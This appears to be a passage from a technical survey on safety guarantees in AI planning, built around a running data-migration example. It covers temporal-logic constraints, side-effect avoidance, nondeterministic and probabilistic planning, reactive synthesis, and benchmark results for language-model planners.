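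The agent now has a fifth action, Notify, which sends the owner a message. Notify has no preconditions and changes none of the four facts. The owner adds the rule "delete only after notifying" and keeps the rule that Delete needs V.

An ordinary forward search can't handle the new rule, because the world state is {} whether or not the agent has sent the message. Notify leads from {} back to {}, which the search has already found, so no plan it returns contains Notify.

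An automaton can store the missing information if it reads the actions as well as the world states. The formula is (¬delete) U notify, where "delete" and "notify" are true just after the agent takes those actions. It also requires the agent to notify the owner at some point, but that makes no difference here because the goal includes a deletion. The automaton has three states:

| Automaton state | After Notify | After Delete | After any other action |
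|---|---|---|---|
| Not notified | Notified | Violated | Not notified |
| Notified | Notified | Notified | Notified |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The product has at most 16 × 3 = 48 states, and the search can reach 16 of them. Eight world states are reachable under the deletion rule, and D is false in six of them. Those six can occur with "not notified" and all eight can occur with "notified", which gives 14 pairs. In the other two pairs, the agent has deleted the old copy without notifying anyone, so the automaton state is "violated" and the search discards them as soon as it finds them.

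In the product, Notify leads from ({}, not notified) to ({}, notified), a state the search has not visited, so the search continues from there. The twelve shortest plans have five actions each, for example "notify, back-up, verify, move, delete". There are twelve because Notify can go in any of the four places before Delete in each of the three previous shortest plans.

### Alternatives to automata

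The owner could get the same result by hand. She would add a fact N, "the owner has been notified", and make it an effect of Notify and a precondition of Delete. This stores the automaton's state as an ordinary fact, so any classical planner can use it. But she must work out which actions matter for each rule. If somebody later adds a Purge action that also deletes the old copy, but forgets to make N a precondition, a plan could delete the copy without notifying the owner. A precondition also can't require anything to happen later, so for a rule such as "verify every backup eventually", she would have to change the goal too.

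PDDL 3.0 offers a middle way. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, work with five of its constraint types:

- **Always(φ):** φ is true in every state.
- **Sometime(φ):** φ is true in at least one state.
- **AtMostOnce(φ):** φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch of the trace.
- **SometimeBefore(φ, ψ):** if φ is true in a state, ψ was true in an earlier one.
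- **SometimeAfter(φ, ψ):** if φ is true in a state, ψ is true in that state or a later one.

These cover most everyday rules and are easier to read than nested formulas, but none of them can express "directly after". They also apply only to sequences of world states, so the rule about notifying still needs the extra fact N.

Some planners check these constraints during the search, while others first compile them away by translating the task into one without constraints. TCORE, a compiler that Luigi Bonassi and others published in 2021, does this with regression. Regressing a formula φ through an action gives the weakest condition that must be true before the action to guarantee φ afterwards. For Always(φ), TCORE adds this condition to the action's preconditions. The data store has the constraint Always(¬D ∨ V). Delete makes D true and doesn't change V, so ¬D ∨ V is true after Delete only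 if V was true before. TCORE therefore adds V to Delete's preconditions, as the owner did by hand, and it would do the same for Purge. For the other constraint types, it also adds "monitoring atoms", which are extra facts that record whether a condition has been true yet.

TCORE needs every action template filled in with every combination of objects before it starts. Mantenoglou and colleagues give the example of an action that picks up a tower of two blocks, which needs a separate copy for every ordered pair of blocks, or 249,500 copies for 500 blocks. They designed two compilers that work directly on the templates, and proved both correct. The output of these compilers is orders of magnitude smaller than that of compilers that fill in the templates, and a leading planner performs competitively on it.

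Full LTLf rules can be compiled in a similar way, by writing the automaton into the task. *When Automata Meet Streams* describes two common designs. Jorge Baier and Sheila McIlraith updated the automaton through extra effects on the ordinary actions. Later researchers inserted special synchronisation actions between the ordinary ones, which lengthens every plan.

A rule about order can often refer to the past instead of the future. For example, "delete only after notifying" becomes "whenever the agent deletes, it has notified at some time in the past". To evaluate such a past-time formula, a planner needs only the current state and the value that each part of the formula had one step earlier. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) uses this fact to turn a task with a past-time goal into an ordinary planning task that is only polynomially larger.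 According to *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020), past-time formulas can express exactly the same rules as LTLf, and their automata take exponentially less computation to build. However, translating a formula from one logic to the other takes a lot of computation, so people get this saving only if they write the rule in past-time form from the start.

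If the only rule is that some condition must never be true, a planner can skip these translations and discard each state in which the condition holds. But it may then waste a lot of time on states from which every route to the goal runs into the forbidden condition. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that learn to recognise these states during the search. In a large experiment, these methods often did better than both translation and simple discarding.

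### Harms that nobody listed

All of these methods need somebody to think of the rule first. Weld and Etzioni gave two examples of what can happen when nobody does. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable files it never backed up.

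They proposed two general kinds of constraint. The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make C false at any point in the plan if it was true at the start. This is weaker than □C, because the agent doesn't have to repair violations that already exist. If somebody had deleted the old copy without a backup before the agent started, D → V would be false in the first state, so no plan could satisfy □(D → V), but dont-disturb(D → V) would still allow the agent to work. Dont-disturb constraints also never conflict with one another, since a plan that changes nothing satisfies them all. The second kind, restore(C), allows the agent to make C false temporarily, provided C is true again at the end. For example, an agent might uncompress a file to print it and compress it again afterwards.

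Weld and Etzioni ranked the constraints strictly. Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal, so the agent refuses an order it can't carry out safely. The goal takes priority over restore, so the agent may leave a mess if it can't achieve the goal otherwise.

Their planner works backwards from the goal, adding actions that achieve what is still missing. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and computes the conditions under which the effect would violate the constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options:

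- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and the planner can add it.
- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
- **Evade:** the planner adds a subgoal that makes the effect harmless.
- **Refuse:** the planner rejects the action and looks for another.

In the data store, Delete violates the constraint dont-disturb(¬D ∨ V) if V is false. The planner can't disavow the effect because D is false at the start, and it can't confront it because Delete always makes D true. So it evades the violation by making V a subgoal, which leads it to add Verify and then Back-up.

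To satisfy restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds clean-up actions, abandoning any clean-up goal it can't achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess, because the first phase may choose a messy action when a clean one would have worked. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, partly, they believed, because most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible.

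These constraints still name particular conditions, such as unverified backups. In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, tried to manage without such a list. They defined a side effect as any change that the plan causes and the goal doesn't explicitly prescribe, and they distinguished three ways to count side effects:

- **Fluent side effects** are facts whose value differs between the start and the end of the plan, although the goal didn't ask for the change. ("Fluent" is another word for a fact that can change.)
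- **Goal side effects** are goals that some agent could have achieved before the plan but can no longer achieve after it.
- **Policy side effects** are cases in which another agent's particular way of reaching its goal no longer works, even if it could still get there by another route.

If the data store had no deletion rule, the plan "move, delete" would have no fluent side effects, because it changes only M and D and the goal asks for both changes. The careful plan "back-up, verify, move, delete" has two, because it also changes B and V. A planner that minimises the number of changed facts therefore chooses the dangerous plan. Counting goal side effects works better. If the owner may later want a verified backup, "move, delete" has one goal side effect, because it makes that backup impossible by deleting the old copy that Back-up needs. "Back-up, move, delete" has none, since the owner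 can still verify the backup later. But this plan deletes the old copy before anyone knows whether the backup is good, so the original deletion rule still gives better protection.

Klassen and colleagues compute these plans by compiling the task into one with action costs, which an optimal planner can solve. To count fluent side effects, they require the planner to tick off every fact after it reaches the goal. Ticking off a fact has a cost of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest side effects. For goal side effects, the planner reaches its own goal and copies the resulting state. From that copy, it must then plan for each of the other agents' goals or incur a penalty for skipping it.

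The main example is a robot truck that has to drive to a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares, though the truck can clean up to three of them. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. A plan that minimised the number of changed facts, or fluent side effects, reduced them from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals, while the goal-preserving plan blocked only one.

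Klassen and colleagues tested 12 problems, three of which were versions of the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. Ordinary plans blocked at least one goal in five of the problems, and the goal-preserving plans blocked none in those five except in the truck problem. The policy-preserving plans eliminated policy side effects in five problems but brought no improvement in four. The researchers warn that these numbers depend heavily on the domain, and with so few problems the experiment mainly shows that the method works as intended.

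Every method of avoiding side effects was also slow, taking at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, which took about half a second per problem. Goal-preserving planning for the truck took 38 seconds. In the storage problem, adding two irrelevant duplicates of each object increased compilation time alone from about 1 second to about 50, because the program, like TCORE, filled in every action template before compiling.

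### Side effects that people want

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that useful work has side effects, so the question is how many to allow. They suggested constraints that tell an agent to use as little as possible of some valuable resource, but noted that it might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. They were also wary of agents that prevent or repair harm done by others. Such an agent doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy away something that a person is still using. It might also neglect its work to look for dangers that it could prevent.

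Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a side effect is good or bad depends on who it affects. If a robot finishes its task still holding the screwdriver, that suits the robot but not the next person who needs the screwdriver. They therefore prefer to count how many of other agents' goals a plan blocks, rather than how many facts it changes. Each goal can also have a weight. If the weight is the probability that the next agent will pursue that goal, the planner minimises the probability of getting in that agent's way. When nobody knows which changes are harmful, Klassen and colleagues consider it prudent to change as little as possible.

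This reply shifts the problem to choosing which goals to list. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may still disrupt goals that nobody included. Someone could also use the same technique to restrict other agents on purpose. The method considers only what is possible immediately after the plan, and it assumes that the other agents wait until then. Most importantly, it can detect only changes that the domain model can represent. If the model has no fact for a broken vase, breaking the vase does not count as a side effect. Modellers usually write domains for one task and leave out everything else. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) therefore argues that side effects may become an important problem for future planners, whose models could be learned from data and contain many more facts than their goals mention.

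### When the rules conflict

A set of reasonable rules can leave no valid plan. For example, a car can't follow both Singapore driving rules when it passes a badly parked vehicle. The same thing happens in the data store if the owner's storage budget runs out and she adds the rule "never make a backup" (□¬B). The goal requires Delete, Delete requires V, and V requires B, so no plan can reach the goal without breaking a rule.

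The safest response is to report that no plan exists, ideally with a certificate, and let a person decide. The report is more useful if it identifies the conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses two kinds of set to do this. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of goals that can't all be achieved together, but could be if any one were dropped. A minimal correction subset is a smallest group whose removal makes the rest achievable. If someone wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to an evening match, and the only conflict is between cooking and the match, dropping either one resolves it. In the data store, the two rules conflict once the goal is fixed, and the owner can drop either one.

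Conflicts can also appear after the agent has started work. De Giacomo and colleagues study agents that receive new goals while working on earlier ones. The automaton for the old goal continues from its current state, a new automaton starts for the new goal, and the planner searches their product. If it finds no solution, the goals conflict. The method does not specify whether the agent should then refuse the new goal or abandon an old one.

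A car on a blocked road shouldn't simply stop and wait for a person to rewrite its rules. One option is to rank the rules in advance and drop the least important first, as Weld and Etzioni's agent gives up tidiness before its goal. Another is to keep all the rules and break them as little as possible. Tumova's 2021 lecture *Formal methods for robot planning* defines a trace's level of violation of a rule as the total duration of the steps that would have to be removed for the trace to satisfy the rule, multiplied by a penalty for that rule. To minimise it, the planner adds transitions to each rule's automaton that skip a step, each weighted by the step's duration times the rule's penalty. The accepting path through the product automaton with the lowest total weight is then the plan with the least violation. A car that plans this way crosses the line around a construction zone only if it has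 to, and returns to its lane as soon as it can.

In the data store example, the result depends on the penalties. Suppose each action takes one unit of time and both rules have a penalty of 1. "Move, delete" breaks the deletion rule only in its last step, so its level of violation is 1. "Move, back-up, verify, delete" keeps the deletion rule, but a backup exists during its last three steps, so its level of violation is 3. The planner therefore chooses the first plan and deletes the unverified data to save storage space. It chooses the second only if the penalty for the deletion rule is more than three times the penalty for the backup rule. Measuring violations by duration makes sense for a car that can return to its lane, but the data loss is permanent, so the owner has to set the deletion penalty high enough to reflect that.

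## What can be guaranteed when actions fail or the environment interferes?

Every action so far has had one outcome, so a planner could predict the whole run before it began. Real actions sometimes fail. Suppose Verify can either succeed or fail in the data store. If it succeeds, V becomes true as before. If it fails, it destroys the backup, so B and V both become false. The owner keeps V as a precondition of Delete and doesn't ask for a notification.

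The plan "back-up, verify, move, delete" now works only if the verification succeeds. If it fails, the agent moves the data and then can't delete the old copy, because V is false. No fixed sequence, however long, can guarantee the goal, because a failure in the last verification before Delete leaves V false. If the agent backs up and verifies twice, for example, the second verification may destroy a backup that passed the first.

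The agent has to react to what happens. It needs a policy, which is a rule that chooses the next action from the current state:

| Current state | Next action |
|---|---|
| No backup | Back-up |
| Unverified backup | Verify |
| Verified backup, data not yet moved | Move |
| Verified backup, data moved | Delete |

The policy stops when it reaches the goal. Nondeterministic planning searches for such policies. Most of the research concerns fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, in which the agent always knows the current state. Each outcome of an action adds and deletes its own facts, so γ(s, a) is now a set of possible next states. If a rule depends on the past, the policy must also take the state of the rule's automaton as input.

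Uncertain outcomes can also make a precondition insufficient. When Verify always succeeded, making V a precondition of Delete was enough to keep □(D → V) true. Now that Verify can fail, an agent that verifies the backup again after deleting the old copy can make V false while D is true. The policy in the table never does this, but a planner that only checks Delete's precondition would allow it.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

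In 2003, Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues described algorithms for three kinds of solution:

- **Weak:** at least one run of the policy reaches the goal.
- **Strong:** every run of the policy reaches the goal, whatever the outcomes.
- **Strong cyclic:** from every state that the policy can lead to, the policy can still reach the goal.

The original four-action plan is a weak solution, since it works if nothing goes wrong. The policy in the table is strong cyclic, because after any number of failures the agent can still make another backup, verify it successfully and finish. It is not strong, because every verification could fail.

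A strong cyclic policy is certain to reach the goal only under a fairness assumption. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives the standard version: if an agent applies an action infinitely often, each of the action's possible effects occurs infinitely often. Under this assumption, verification can't fail forever, but it can fail any number of times before it succeeds.

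Assuming fairness is reasonable when failures are random, like rolls of a die, but not when they have a lasting cause, such as a faulty disk or a person who corrupts every backup. The rule about deletion doesn't depend on fairness. If every verification fails, the agent keeps backing up and verifying but never deletes the old copy, so the only guarantee lost is that it will eventually finish.

### Working backwards from the goal

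To find a strong solution, a planner can start from the goal and collect the states from which the agent can force a run to reach it:

T₀ = the set of goal states

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ ∪ {s : some action applicable in s has all its outcomes in Tᵢ}

The planner repeats the second step until it adds no new states. The result is called a "fixed point", because another repetition would leave it unchanged. In the data store, the computation goes as follows:

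1. T₀ contains the states in which M and D are both true.
2. {B, V, M} joins, because Delete leads from it to a goal state and has no other outcome.
3. {B, V} joins, because Move leads from it to {B, V, M}.
4. No other reachable state joins. In {B} and {B, M}, Verify might succeed, but its other outcome has no backup and is not in the set. In {} and {M}, no action leads into the set. In {B, V, D}, the agent can no longer move the data.

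The computation adds only the two reachable states that have a verified backup and an old copy. It never adds the initial state, so the task has no strong solution.

The proof that this method is sound resembles the one for forward search. Each state added in Tᵢ₊₁ has an action whose outcomes are all in Tᵢ. An agent that always takes this action gets at least one layer closer to the goal at each step, so it arrives within i + 1 steps. The method is also complete. In any state outside the final set, every applicable action has at least one outcome that is also outside, so bad outcomes can keep the agent from the goal forever. A checker can confirm this property one state at a time without repeating the search, so the set of states outside serves as a certificate that no plan starting from them is guaranteed to reach the goal.

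For weak solutions, the planner requires only one outcome of the action to be in the previous set. It then adds {B, M} in the same step as {B, V}, adds {B} and {M} in the next step, and adds the initial state in the step after that.

Planners can find strong cyclic solutions by elimination. They start with every pair of a state and an applicable action, and remove pairs in states from which the remaining pairs can't reach the goal. They also remove any pair with an outcome that is neither a goal state nor a state with a remaining pair, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. In the data store, the goal is unreachable from {B, V, D}, so the planner removes the pairs in that state first. It then removes Delete in {B, V}, because it leads there. Finally, for each state, the planner chooses a remaining action with an outcome closer to the goal. The policy in the table is one possible result.

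Some tasks have no goal and require only that the agent avoid bad states. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must never crash into a wall. For these tasks, the planner can use a simpler elimination. It removes the bad states, then repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead to a removed state, until no such state is left. The agent can stay in the remaining states forever. Shields, which restrict what a learned agent may do, use the same computation.

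### Large nondeterministic tasks

Strong FOND planning is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is solvable in time exponential in the size of the input but no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

Planners avoid listing each state by describing whole sets of them. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) does this using preconditions and goals that only require facts to be true. Under this condition, if the agent can force the goal from some state, it can also force it from any state where the same facts and others are true. The planner therefore stores only the smallest sets of facts that are sufficient to force the goal.

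If the fact O, "the old copy exists", replaces "not D", two such sets, {M, D} and {V, O}, describe every reachable state in the data store from which the agent can force the goal. The initial state, {O}, contains neither set, so the agent cannot force the goal from there. The computation also produces {D, O}, which is impossible because the old copy cannot be both deleted and present. FONDANT looks for combinations of facts that can never be true together and discards the sets that contain them.

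Aminof and colleagues compared FONDANT with two earlier planners on 213 tasks that have strong solutions, allowing half an hour and 16 GiB of memory for each. FONDANT solved all 213, taking at most 12.2 seconds on any task, while PR2 solved 204 and FOND-SAT solved 162. PR2 was often faster on small tasks, and had solved 139 tasks after 0.2 seconds, compared with 92 for FONDANT. For another nine tasks, FONDANT proved within 3.8 seconds that no strong solution exists. PR2 either ran out of time on these or ruled out only policies of limited complexity, and FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine.

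The benchmark overstates how often strong solutions exist, because the team changed two of its eight domains. In the travel domain Zenotravel, some actions could originally have no effect, and no task had a strong solution. In Tireworld, where a car can get a flat tyre, changing the tyre could originally fail, and only 3 of 15 tasks had a strong solution. The team removed these outcomes for every planner, as FOND-SAT's developers appear to have done. Many real actions can fail repeatedly, so designers will often have to accept a weaker guarantee, such as that of a strong cyclic policy.

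### Reactive synthesis as a game

In FOND planning, the environment determines only the outcomes of the agent's own actions. In many systems, other things happen at every step, such as users sending requests, disks failing or pedestrians crossing the road. The system may also have to run indefinitely. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied how to synthesise such systems from LTL specifications.

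The problem can be described as a game in which, each round, the agent sets the variables in a set Y and the environment then sets those in a set X. A strategy for the agent maps every finite sequence of environment moves to the agent's next move. A strategy is winning if the agent satisfies the specification by following it, whatever the environment does. A specification is realizable if the agent has a winning strategy.

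Having a strategy that guarantees a rule is a stronger condition than the rule being satisfiable, which requires only one suitable run. For example, some runs satisfy the rule "make a backup in the step before the disk fails, and at no other time" by luck. But the agent can't know when the disk will fail, so no strategy guarantees it.

A solver typically turns the formula into an automaton and treats its states as positions in a game. Pnueli and Rosner showed that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ grows from about 4.3 billion when n is 5 to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ when n is 6.

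Solvers still handle many useful specifications. The 2025 reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, had 1,586 specifications in its LTL track and allowed an hour and 160 GB of memory for each. According to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and the runner-up, SemML, 1,295. One specification describes a circuit that receives signals from 27 clients and reports when all of them have finished since its last report. In the same paper, the language model GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the specifications. A model checker tested each circuit it proposed and returned counterexamples for up to two rounds of corrections.

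*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) notes that ltlsynt's output is correct by construction, so in principle it needs no checking. The researchers still ran the competition's checker on all of its results, which is sensible given the planner bugs that others have found.

### LTLf and GR(1)

De Giacomo and Vardi extended synthesis to LTLf in 2015. The solver converts the formula to a DFA, and the agent wins by reaching an accepting state and stopping there, so the solver can use the same backward computation as a strong planner. This takes polynomial time in the size of the DFA, but the DFA can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and LTLf synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

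LTLf is still easier to work with. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo and colleagues write that LTLf solvers scale significantly better than LTL solvers. LTLf synthesis uses DFAs, which are easy to minimise and can be stored compactly as logical formulas.

The same method applies to a FOND task if the environment's moves represent the outcomes of the agent's actions. In *PDDL to DFA*, De Giacomo and colleagues tried this on 170 tasks, using a laptop with 12 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds. They built automata for 105 and solved 33. The largest task they solved in a driving domain had 298 facts and 467 actions, but they solved only 6 of 50 tasks in the standard blocks domain. Their solver uses a plain backward search, so these results don't show the limits of the approach.

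Another option is to restrict the form of the specification. The fragment GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", has its main part in this form:

(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

A GR(1) specification requires the agent to make every guarantee gⱼ come true infinitely often if every assumption aᵢ about the environment does. It can also restrict the initial values of the agent and the environment, and what each may do from one step to the next. For the data store, the specification could require the agent to keep producing verified backups if the disk keeps coming back online.

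In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed how to solve these games in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Their algorithm works through the guarantees in turn. From every winning state, the agent can either force the game to reach the next guarantee or prevent one of the assumptions from recurring. The number of states can still be exponential in the number of variables, but the algorithm avoids the second exponential. Designers have to write their rules in this form, though, and some rules don't fit. For example, □◇ can require something to happen repeatedly, but it can't directly require that something eventually becomes true and stays true.

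### When an assumption makes the guarantee empty

Few useful specifications are realizable if the environment can do anything. Designers therefore add an assumption E about the environment and ask for a strategy that satisfies E → φ, where φ is the specification. A run that violates E satisfies this implication automatically. De Giacomo and colleagues build this into their automata, where an agent that has broken no rule wins when it reaches the goal or when the environment breaks the domain's rules.

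The plan "back up, verify, move, delete" is a strong solution for the data store if we assume that verification never fails. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover runs in which verification fails.

The position of the safety rule in the formula matters too. Suppose the owner removes V from Delete's preconditions and puts the rule into φ, so that the specification is

E → (□(D → V) ∧ ◇(M ∧ D))

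After a failed verification, E is false. The agent may then delete the old copy with no backup, and the run still satisfies the specification. A safer version is

□(D → V) ∧ (E → ◇(M ∧ D))

Now the agent has to keep the rule in every run, and only its duty to finish depends on the assumption.

If the assumptions contradict one another, no run satisfies E, so every strategy satisfies the first formula. A solver can then correctly report success and return a strategy that deletes the old copy immediately. The agent may also be able to make a consistent assumption false. If E says that the disk never fills up, the agent can satisfy the formula without meeting its obligations by filling the disk with backups. Designers can detect both problems by reversing the roles and looking for an environment strategy that keeps E true whatever the agent does. If there is none, the agent can force E to fail.

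### Best-effort strategies

When a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a strategy that defeats every agent strategy. In the data store, the environment only has to make every verification fail. A solver can output the environment's strategy as evidence, and a model checker can confirm it. Unrealizable specifications are common in the competition. Of the 1,392 specifications that GPT-5.5 solved on its first attempt in *Natural Synthesis*, 752 were unrealizable.

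The designer can add an assumption such as fairness, or accept a weaker goal. For example, the owner could ask the agent either to finish the move or to leave the old copy intact and report a failed verification. This weaker goal has a strong solution, since the agent can try once and then report.

The designer can also keep the goal and ask for a best-effort strategy. One strategy strictly dominates another if it reaches the goal against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it. In the data store, a strategy that gives up after ten failed verifications is not best-effort, because one that does the same but keeps trying after the tenth failure succeeds whenever the first does, and sometimes when it doesn't.

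Best-effort strategies always exist, and if strong solutions exist, the best-effort strategies are exactly those solutions. Aminof and colleagues build a best-effort policy from the two sets that the backward computations produce. The agent follows a strong solution if one exists from its current state, and otherwise a weak solution if one exists. If neither exists, it can do anything, because it can no longer reach the goal.

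In a comparison on 47 tasks, FONDANT answered 46 and BeSyftP, an earlier best-effort planner, answered 34. On the 34 tasks that both answered, FONDANT took 0.3 seconds on average and BeSyftP took 75. Of the 46 tasks FONDANT answered, 36 had strong solutions, 8 had only weak ones and 2 had neither.

A best-effort strategy can still be reckless, because the definition is based only on whether runs reach the goal. Suppose the data store has a faster form of verification that, when it fails, corrupts both the old copy and the backup. A policy that uses it can be best-effort, even though a failure makes the goal unreachable and destroys the data. The slower policy doesn't dominate it, because in some possible environments the fast verification works and the slow one always fails. A strong cyclic policy would avoid the fast verification. A designer who wants a best-effort strategy has to add a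 separate rule against losing the data.

### Guarantees with probabilities

So far, we have treated each failure as either possible or impossible. If the probability of each failure is known, a planner can calculate how often a policy succeeds. Suppose each attempt to verify a backup succeeds independently with probability 0.9. The probability that three attempts all fail is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the agent has a verified backup within three attempts with probability 0.999. If it retries until verification succeeds, it needs about 1.1 attempts on average.

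The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each state s′ that action *a* can lead to from state *s*. Let p(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from *s* that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in goal states, and in other states with an applicable action it satisfies

p(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over all the possible next states. A standard algorithm, value iteration, starts with p = 0 in every state outside the goal and applies this equation repeatedly. It is a numerical version of the backward computation. In the data store, the value of the initial state becomes 0.9 after four rounds, which is enough for one attempt and the other two actions. It rises to 0.99 after six rounds and 0.999 after eight, and it approaches 1. To handle temporal rules, the planner applies the same method to pairs of a world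 state and an automaton state.

In a finite MDP, a strong cyclic policy that depends only on the current state reaches the goal with probability 1, as long as each outcome has a fixed probability above zero. The exact probabilities don't affect this result, but they do affect the chance of success within a limited number of attempts. If each verification independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the probability of success within three attempts is 0.999. If the rate is only 80 percent, the probability of three failures rises from 0.001 to 0.008. Independence matters even more. If one disk in a hundred makes every verification fail, the probability of three failures is about 0.011 even if the other disks keep the 90 percent rate, and no number of attempts can raise the probability of success above 0.99.

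Models can also allow for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, for example by using a range for each one and calculating the worst case. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a sequence of increasingly expressive models, but advise choosing the one that suits the application rather than defaulting to the most expressive.

### When the agent can't see everything

All of these policies assume that the agent knows the outcome of each action. Suppose instead that a failed verification gives no error message and the agent can't inspect the backup. After "back-up, verify", the state is either {B, V} or {}, and the agent can't tell which. Backing up and verifying again doesn't help, because the latest verification may also have failed. The agent can never be certain that V is true, so it can never safely delete the old copy. Fairness doesn't help either, because the agent wouldn't know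 when a verification had succeeded.

Under partial observability, a policy chooses actions based on the agent's belief state, which is the set of all world states consistent with what the agent has seen. An action is safe to take only if it is applicable in every state in that set. The number of possible belief states grows exponentially with the number of world states, so the data store's 16 combinations of facts make 65,535 belief states. This growth raises the complexity of strong planning from EXPTIME-complete under full observability to 2EXPTIME-complete.

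LTLf synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete when some variables are hidden from the agent, but the agent's task becomes harder. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a hidden input u, a visible input i and an output o. If u is true in the last step, o must have equalled i at some point. If u is false in the last step, i or o must have been true at some point. A controller that sees both inputs before it sets o can finish in one step, because it knows which requirement applies. A controller that can't see u has to meet both requirements. When i is false, setting o to false meets only the first and setting o to true meets only the second, so the controller needs two steps.

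An earlier implementation of belief states was triply exponential in the worst case. Alon and colleagues avoid this by representing each belief state as a single formula and merging belief states whose formulas are logically equivalent. They also create belief states only as the solver needs them, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds a winning strategy.

They tested this method on 1,617 tasks designed with hidden variables and on 150 two-player games from the competition. For the games, they hid a random half of the environment's variables and repeated the experiment ten times. With a limit of 90 seconds per run, the new solver was about 5 to 7,900 times faster than the better of two earlier tools, depending on the type of task. In every case they solved, the tools agreed on whether the specification was realizable.

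Combining hidden information with probabilities gives a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A belief state is then a probability distribution over world states, and there are infinitely many possible belief states. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Planners can still give guarantees if they limit the number of steps or the policy's memory. If they find no adequate policy within those limits, one may still exist outside them.

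## What can language models add to planning without losing the guarantee?

A language model given a planning task in PDDL can write a plan directly, but nothing ensures that every action is applicable or that the final state satisfies the goal. The guarantee has to come from another program, and its strength depends on whether the model writes a candidate plan, a heuristic, parts of the search program, or a program that solves every task in a domain.

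### How well do language models plan?

Studies from 2022 to 2024 found that language models failed even on small planning tasks. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models can't plan by themselves, but can suggest plans to a reliable verifier. Developers then began training models to reason at length before answering, and the results improved. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), Goebel and Zips tested nine models on 93 tasks. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, each solved 63.4 percent. They did well on tasks about stacking blocks and running lifts, but struggled with those about a robot mixing drinks or tidying a house.

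Language models can now plan. Corrêa and colleagues tested seven language models and three classical planners on the same 360 difficult tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. They generated new tasks to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and an answer counted only if VAL accepted it.

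The team also ran a version with random strings in place of all the names. In the data store, for instance, Delete might become "xq7", so a model could no longer use the name to guess what the action does. Classical planners ignore names, so their results stay the same.

| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
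| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches, while the best planner in that domain solved 31. It solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34.

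Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Similar tasks in its training data may have helped it there. But when random names replaced the originals, its total fell by seven both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never identified (from 141 to 134). Memory of familiar domains is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it can plan without meaningful names.

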